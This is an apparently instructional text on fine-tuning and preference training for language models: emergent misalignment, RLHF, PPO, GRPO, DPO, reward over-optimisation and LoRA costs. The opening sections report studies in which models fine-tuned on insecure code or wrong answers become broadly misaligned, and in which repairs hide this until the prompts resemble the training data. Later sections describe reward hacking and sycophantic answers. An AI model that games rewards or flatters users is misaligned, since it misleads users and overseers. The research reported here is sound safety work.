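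Training on wrong answers in other subjects has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI built sets of 6,000 questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when they trained it on wrong answers, but not when they trained it on correct answers to the same questions. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

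How often fine-tuning causes this misalignment depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in content to the test questions, made all 12 misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data, such as response length, strongly affected both the misalignment and attempts to reverse it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates behaved very differently.

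### Why it spreads, and how to prevent it

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. If the model represents a malicious or reckless speaker, strengthening that representation makes the bad answers in the training set more probable and so lowers the loss. The same speaker would also give bad answers on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters by breaking GPT-4o's activations down into many directions. One direction, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed those answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found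 similar directions in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the explanation during training. He had a 14-billion-weight model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. From the differences in the model's activations, he found a few directions that represent the speaker. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model. The method has a serious flaw as a remedy, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training set. The result comes from one model and one independent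 researcher.

Stopping training earlier is simpler. Schreiber and Goldstein compared versions of each model saved during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions OpenAI doesn't release, they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Neither remedy works in every case. When models were trained on the medical advice, no saved version had learned 90% of the task and stayed aligned.

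*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of different learning schedules, which produced no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible, since a model can do nearly all of a task before its loss reaches the minimum. They imply that a developer may have to accept a higher loss to avoid broad misalignment.

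Good data can also reverse the effect, at least on standard tests. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

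Mixing good and bad data from the start had the same weakness. With 20% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The original study's educational control also produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained cues from training. A developer who repairs a model this way needs to test it on prompts that resemble the bad data as well as on general ones. Checking the data before training avoids that problem but can miss subtle errors.

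### Forgetting and its remedies

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They measure it by running the same tests, on tasks the training set doesn't cover, before and after training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which SFT lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by 33.2 percentage points on average. One test requires a correct solution to a mathematics problem under an extra condition, such as using only lowercase letters, so a model that has improved at mathematics but forgotten how to follow instructions fails it.

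The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing general data into the fine-tuning set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models that have already had instruction training. Developers without access to the original data can have the model generate a substitute before fine-tuning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used both original training data for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, and that model's own answers to general prompts. The extra tokens require more computing. If half the tokens are replay, the run takes twice as many operations as training on the new examples alone.

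Fewer steps and smaller updates keep the model closer to its starting point, and running SFT with LoRA also restricts the change. In the insecure-code experiments, 13 runs made open models significantly less truthful on a standard test. Early stopping prevented this in 11 of them while keeping 99% of task performance on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

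Finding the right step also takes computing. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a version of the model every five steps, about eight per run, and checked each version's alignment with three answers to each of 240 prompts. One run therefore required generating and grading about 5,760 answers, slightly more than its 5,400 training examples.

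## How are models trained on human preferences, and what does that consume?

Preference training needs only a judgement about which of several answers is better, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs someone to write a good answer to every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both use these judgements to train models. In 2022, RLHF took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. Reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since then, but the number and quality of the judgements still limit how much of it a developer can usefully do.

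### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives the model a reasonable starting point. In the second, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, people mark which they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. In the third, the fine-tuned model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

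The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The developer replaces its last step, which would produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$. Nobody knows what the right number is for any answer, so the developer needs a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

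$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that an annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives "It's Canberra" a score of 1.5 and "Yes, that's right" a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will prefer "It's Canberra".

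The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one,

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the correction 1 point above the agreement, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the correction and 1.31 when the annotator chose the agreement. When many people judge the same pair, the gap that minimises the average loss is 1 if 73% prefer the correction and 2.9 if 95% do. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

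### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third stage, researchers call the model in training the policy, $\pi_\theta$. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The goal is a high average score with little movement away from the reference:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The program usually applies the penalty to each answer separately, by subtracting $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ from its score. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, so an answer with a score of 1.5 that has become 20 times as probable as under the reference loses only 0.06. When the scores come from a reward model, the penalty keeps the policy away from answers that the fine-tuned model would almost never write. Scores are least reliable on those answers because the reward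 model learned from ones the fine-tuned model wrote.

The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each round has four steps:

1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty.
3. A value model predicts, at each token, the score that the answer will eventually receive. The actual result minus this prediction is the advantage, which is positive when the answer turns out better than expected.
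4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

PPO limits how much the policy can change in one round. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated it. With InstructGPT's settings, moving this ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 does not improve the training objective. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.05 and a positive advantage, raising it above 0.06 in that round would bring no further improvement.

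PPO therefore keeps four models in memory. The table uses the earlier figures of 16 bytes per weight for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one, and assumes all four have 8 billion weights. The last column gives the number of operations per weight for each token of an answer.

| Model | Purpose | Trained in this stage? | Memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 128 GB | 8 |
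| Reference | Supplies probabilities for the penalty | No | 16 GB | 2 |
| Reward | Scores finished answers | No | 16 GB | 2 |
| Value | Predicts the score from a partial answer | Yes | 128 GB | 6 |
| Total | | | 288 GB | 18 |

SFT on the same model needs 128 GB and 6 operations. Both totals exclude stored activations. The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward and value models with 6 billion weights for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because larger reward models were less stable in training.

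### What GRPO drops

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works without the value model, which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically as large as the policy. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the value model's prediction. The advantage of answer $i$ is

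$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation of its scores. If the assistant writes four replies to the Sydney user and only one corrects the claim, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correction gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage.

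In the table's example, dropping the value model lowers memory from 288 GB to 160 GB and operations per token from 18 to 12, but the policy has to generate more answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), GRPO typically needs groups of 64 or more answers to be about as stable as PPO.

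That number can vary. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used groups of 16 in very long runs that remained stable. They also left out the KL penalty, as several other large projects have done, so they didn't need a reference model. Their final recipe discards any group in which all the answers have the same score, because every advantage in it is zero.

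### What InstructGPT used

InstructGPT is the best-documented early example of what the three stages consume. About 40 contractors supplied the human work.

| Stage | Training prompts from contractors | Training prompts from customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
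| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model's data contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together. The number of prompts is therefore a better measure of how much the model could learn from the data.

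To test whether a reward model's predictions carry over to other people, the team split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in those four groups, and 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the group left out. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Because people disagree this often, even a reward model that had learned the majority view perfectly couldn't do much better than that at predicting single judgements.

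In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generated 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, or about eight answers per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report computing in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 units and reinforcement learning took 60, which are 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

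The team used some of the 60 units to keep the model from losing abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning alone had made it worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension, so they mixed in eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy generated. Raising the KL penalty instead lowered the reward and did not fully restore the lost abilities.

InstructGPT still had the example assistant's fault after this training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of their prompts contained false premises, and believe that deliberately collecting more of them would greatly reduce the problem. The instructions to annotators may also have contributed, because the team told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness while collecting training data, and reversed the order only for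 the final evaluation.

### How the scale has changed

Since 2022, developers have put much more computing into reinforcement learning, and a large part of it goes to tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs tests on the code written for a programming task. This training needs no human comparisons or reward model, so the supply of labels no longer limits the length of a run.

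DeepSeek used GRPO with checkable tasks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took 512 graphics processors (GPUs) about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computing used to pretrain the model. The full DeepSeek-R1 took about another 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 to create its SFT data. Khatri and colleagues also report that the computing used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

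Their own study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including a single run of 100,000 on a model with only 8 billion weights. In their standard setting, each training step generates 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems. An answer can be more than 14,000 tokens long, so one step can produce 11 million tokens. A step for InstructGPT produced at most about half a million, because its answers were limited to 1,000 tokens.

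They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computing $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 1$, a run needs four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to achieve 80% of the gain and nine times to achieve 90%. Many popular adjustments to the algorithm changed how quickly a run approached the ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. One exception was calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

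Smaller projects use much less computing. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a reinforcement learning run on programming problems took about 600 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights and about 11,300 for one with 32 billion. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, compared with about 17,205 for SFT. That count leaves out discarded runs and experiments, and the projects used different processors, so the figures only show orders of magnitude.

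The best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining, may grow with the total amount of computing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that this share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. The trend may not continue for commercial models, which are far larger.

Checkable tasks also avoid a weakness of reward models. DeepSeek used only rule-based scores for R1-Zero because a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, according to its explanation quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). For the full R1, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that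 the helpfulness model did lead to reward hacking, in which high scores came with worse performance on complex reasoning.

A program with a list of capitals could partly check the Sydney example by giving a reply 1 point if it contains "Canberra". But the sycophantic reply "You're right, and Canberra is lovely too" would also earn the point, so rules can fail in the same way as reward models. Other kinds of sycophancy, such as unearned praise for a poem, can't be checked against a list, so developers still depend on people's judgements or on a model that imitates them.

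### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and some of the patterns it learns are accidental. For example, corrections tend to be longer than the reply "Yes, that's right". If annotators prefer the corrections in a few hundred pairs, those pairs give little evidence of whether they liked the accuracy or the length. At first this makes no difference, because the assistant raises its score by correcting users. Once it does that reliably, it can still raise its score by padding its replies. The answers then get worse while the score improves, which researchers call over-optimisation.

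Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the annotators with a reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion weights. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

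The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4. It falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25 and to zero at about 55, so a developer who trains that far loses all the improvement. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A larger policy didn't help, as the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence with 6 billion weights as with 1.2 billion.

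With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not make up for a lack of data. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may be sensitive to their settings.

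They found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a simple argument. Suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and say nothing about the rest. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't gain more than that. A second limit comes from the divergence: a policy that moves by at most $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, the limits give

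$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the largest possible gain is $3.3\sigma$. A million comparisons raise it to $4.5\sigma$, so a hundred times the data buys about 37% more improvement. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop. In the example, moving the policy further than a divergence of about 5 can't help with 10,000 comparisons, and the corresponding limit for a million is about 10.

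In experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on them. Curves of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The exact curve may differ in practice, because the annotator was again a model and the researchers optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled answers instead of running reinforcement learning. The main implication, which agrees with the results of Gao and colleagues, is that extra computing stops helping once it has exhausted the information in the comparisons.

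Better reward models have not eliminated over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The survey cites work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These agree with held-out labels more often than reward models that score immediately, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers use the reward models to train a policy. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't establish that a reward model will remain reliable during optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished assistant with new human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail.

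### How DPO turns the objective into a loss on pairs

DPO aims at the same penalised objective as RLHF. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the ideal policy $\pi^*$ given earlier, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides the result by $Z(x)$. The obstacle was $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

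$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal policy. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for reward models then becomes

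$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

All the probabilities in this formula come from forward passes through the two models. The assistant serves as its own reward model, and the implicit score of an answer $y$ is $\beta\rho(y)$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made "It's Canberra" 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and "Yes, that's right" 0.37 times as probable, a log-ratio of −1. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3) = 0.55$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

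The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It is scaled by a weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example, and approaches zero as the margin grows. Pairs the model still ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

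### What DPO saves, and how well it works

DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the slow token-by-token generation of answers during training. It keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and the backward passes. For a model with 8 billion weights, the policy and the reference take 144 GB, half of the 288 GB in the PPO example. Each answer token takes 8 operations per weight instead of 18. Because the pairs don't change, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and then remove that model from memory.

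Somebody still has to produce and compare the answers in the pairs. Many developers reuse public datasets whose answers were generated by a different model from the one they are training. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, so that it resembles the model that generated them.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, although the preferred answer has become less probable in the first case. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers where the loss is at its minimum once one of them has probability zero, however the model divides the remaining probability between the other two. With the Sydney pair, the assistant could therefore stop saying "Yes, that's right" but change the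 subject instead of saying Canberra. In PPO, the assistant would generate such evasive replies during training and the reward model would score them, so training could correct the fault if the scores were sound.

DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting the objective for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The 2026 survey on reward hacking adds that answer quality can start to decline before the first pass through the data ends. Developers using DPO have no separate reward score to watch, so they need outside judgements to decide when to stop training.

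No method has consistently produced better answers in comparisons. In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that PPO did better on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with preference labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. The paper attributes DPO's weaker results partly to differences between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write.

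*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares the methods on small open models, with average scores over eight kinds of task:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |

PPO is best on one model and worst on the other, and no method moves either score by more than 0.15. In a third model family, the three methods score within 0.04 of each other. Other variants of direct preference learning differed more, and one called ORPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score to 2.12. These results don't justify the computing PPO needs for a small model, but they are weak evidence about large models or long runs, where fresh answers matter more.

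A compromise is to run DPO online, where the current model regularly writes new pairs and people or another model label them. This reduces the mismatch between the model and its data, but it brings back generation during training and requires a steady supply of labels. For the example assistant, a developer could start with the offline version and a few thousand pairs. The blind spot in the loss affects which pairs to include. Some should favour a clear correction over an evasive reply, and others should favour plain agreement over a needless correction when users rightly say Canberra.

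## What does LoRA make cheaper?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mainly saves memory and storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, it cuts the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser from 128 GB to about 16 GB, and each fine-tuned version takes up megabytes instead of gigabytes. A training step still takes about two thirds as much computing as when training all the weights, and LoRA needs just as many examples or generated answers.

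### How an adapter changes a layer

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in only a few independent directions, so training doesn't have to adjust every weight separately. If $W$ is the frozen matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are the two thin ones that together form an adapter, the layer uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has as many rows as $W$ but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has as many columns as $W$ but only $r$ rows. The rank, $r$, is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix counted earlier, the rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, 0.39% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

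At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. For an incoming vector $x$, $Ax$ is one number, and the adapter multiplies $B$ by that number and adds the result to the output. In the example assistant, training could produce an $A$ that makes $Ax$ large when the user's claim is false and almost zero when it is true, and a $B$ that makes a correction more likely.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is zero when the other is zero.

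The constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's scale. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 products, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the first update has the same expected size at any rank. Developers can therefore change the rank without searching for a very different learning rate. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

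Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, but adapters on the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights, worked better in later experiments. Thinking Machines compared two sets of adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one on the attention layers and one on the feed-forward layers, each with about 250 million parameters. The feed-forward set learned much better, and using adapters on both kinds of layer brought no further gain.

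After training, a developer can compute $W'$ once and store it, so the model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a server can keep one copy of the original model and apply a different adapter for each customer.

### Memory and storage

Training needs a gradient, a 32-bit copy and Adam's two averages only for the parameters it adjusts. Rank-8 adapters on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B contain about 22 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take up 0.35 GB, compared with 16 GB for the frozen weights.

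Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 adapters on two attention matrices per layer, the file for one fine-tuned version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would therefore take up about 354 GB, including the original model, instead of 35 TB.

The frozen weights then take up the most memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces this by storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values. Because pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, QLoRA places these values close together near zero and further apart at the extremes, so that each represents about the same number of weights.

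In QLoRA, every block of 64 weights shares a scaling constant. Stored at 32 bits, these constants would add half a bit per weight, but QLoRA compresses them to 0.127 bits per weight. It can also move optimiser data to the computer's main memory when a long text would otherwise exceed the GPU's memory.

| 8-billion-weight model | All weights | LoRA, rank 8 | QLoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights in memory | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
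| Adapters, gradients and optimiser data | 112 GB | 0.35 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.4 GB | 4.5 GB |
| File for each fine-tuned version | 16 GB | 44 MB | 44 MB |

The table's figures are calculated minimums. Dettmers and colleagues put the 4-bit weights of a 7-billion-weight model at 5.0 GB. The table also excludes activations, which LoRA hardly reduces, because the slope for $A$ depends on the same input vector as the slope for $W$ would. In the same model, the gradients for the layers' inputs took up 567 MB when training on one text at a time, while the adapters took up 26 MB, so making the adapters smaller would have saved very little memory.

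QLoRA lowered the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one GPU. Dettmers and colleagues used it to train a chatbot of that size in 24 hours. They report that storing the weights in 4 bits did not reduce quality, although their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning covered models of up to 3 billion weights. The choice of data still mattered, as 9,000 examples from one dataset produced a better chatbot than 450,000 from another.

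### Why a step still takes two thirds of the computing

LoRA removes one of the three large calculations in a training step. Suppose that $W$ is an $N$ by $N$ matrix. Thinking Machines counts the multiplications for one token, each of which comes with an addition:

| Calculation | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass through $W$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Slopes for the incoming activations | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
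| Slopes for $W$ | $N^2$ | 0 |
| Forward and backward passes through $A$ and $B$ | 0 | $6Nr$ |
| Total | $3N^2$ | $2N^2 + 6Nr$ |

The slopes for the incoming activations remain necessary because adapters in earlier layers need them. Dividing the totals gives

$$\frac{2N^2+6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$, LoRA takes 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 79% at rank 256. At rank 8, the earlier figure of 6 operations per weight per token therefore falls to about 4. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a 25% reduction in training time per token, somewhat less than the theoretical third. QLoRA doesn't reduce the arithmetic further, because it converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication.

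LoRA saves a smaller share of the computing in reinforcement learning, because the model still has to generate every answer. In the earlier GRPO example, LoRA reduces the operations per weight for each token from 12 to about 10. The original weights can also serve as the reference model when the program switches the adapter off. The program then doesn't need to store a second copy of the model, but it still has to do the computing for the reference model.

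LoRA may make the reference model unnecessary. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion weights without a KL penalty. With LoRA, the models kept their accuracy on reasoning tasks and training took less time. The KL divergence from the original model grew with the rank, as the researchers had predicted from their analysis of a one-layer network, so a low rank seems to partly replace the penalty. The runs were short, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

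### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The experiments used one pass through the Tulu 3 dataset and a subset of OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning examples, with the learning rate tuned separately for each setting. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered the loss at nearly the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and this happened earlier at lower ranks.

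Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to limited capacity. Earlier research on artificial datasets found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight after long training. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, so by that estimate it can store about 6 million bits. Memorising all of LIMA's answers would take at most about 685,000 bits, at roughly one bit per token. A thousand 30-token corrections for the example assistant would take about 30,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter should therefore have enough capacity for small datasets like these, although training may not use that capacity well.

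LoRA's results also depend on the learning rate and batch size. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and around 15 times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. Thinking Machines has no adequate theory for the ratio. On a 10,000-example set, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's when the batches were large, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches.

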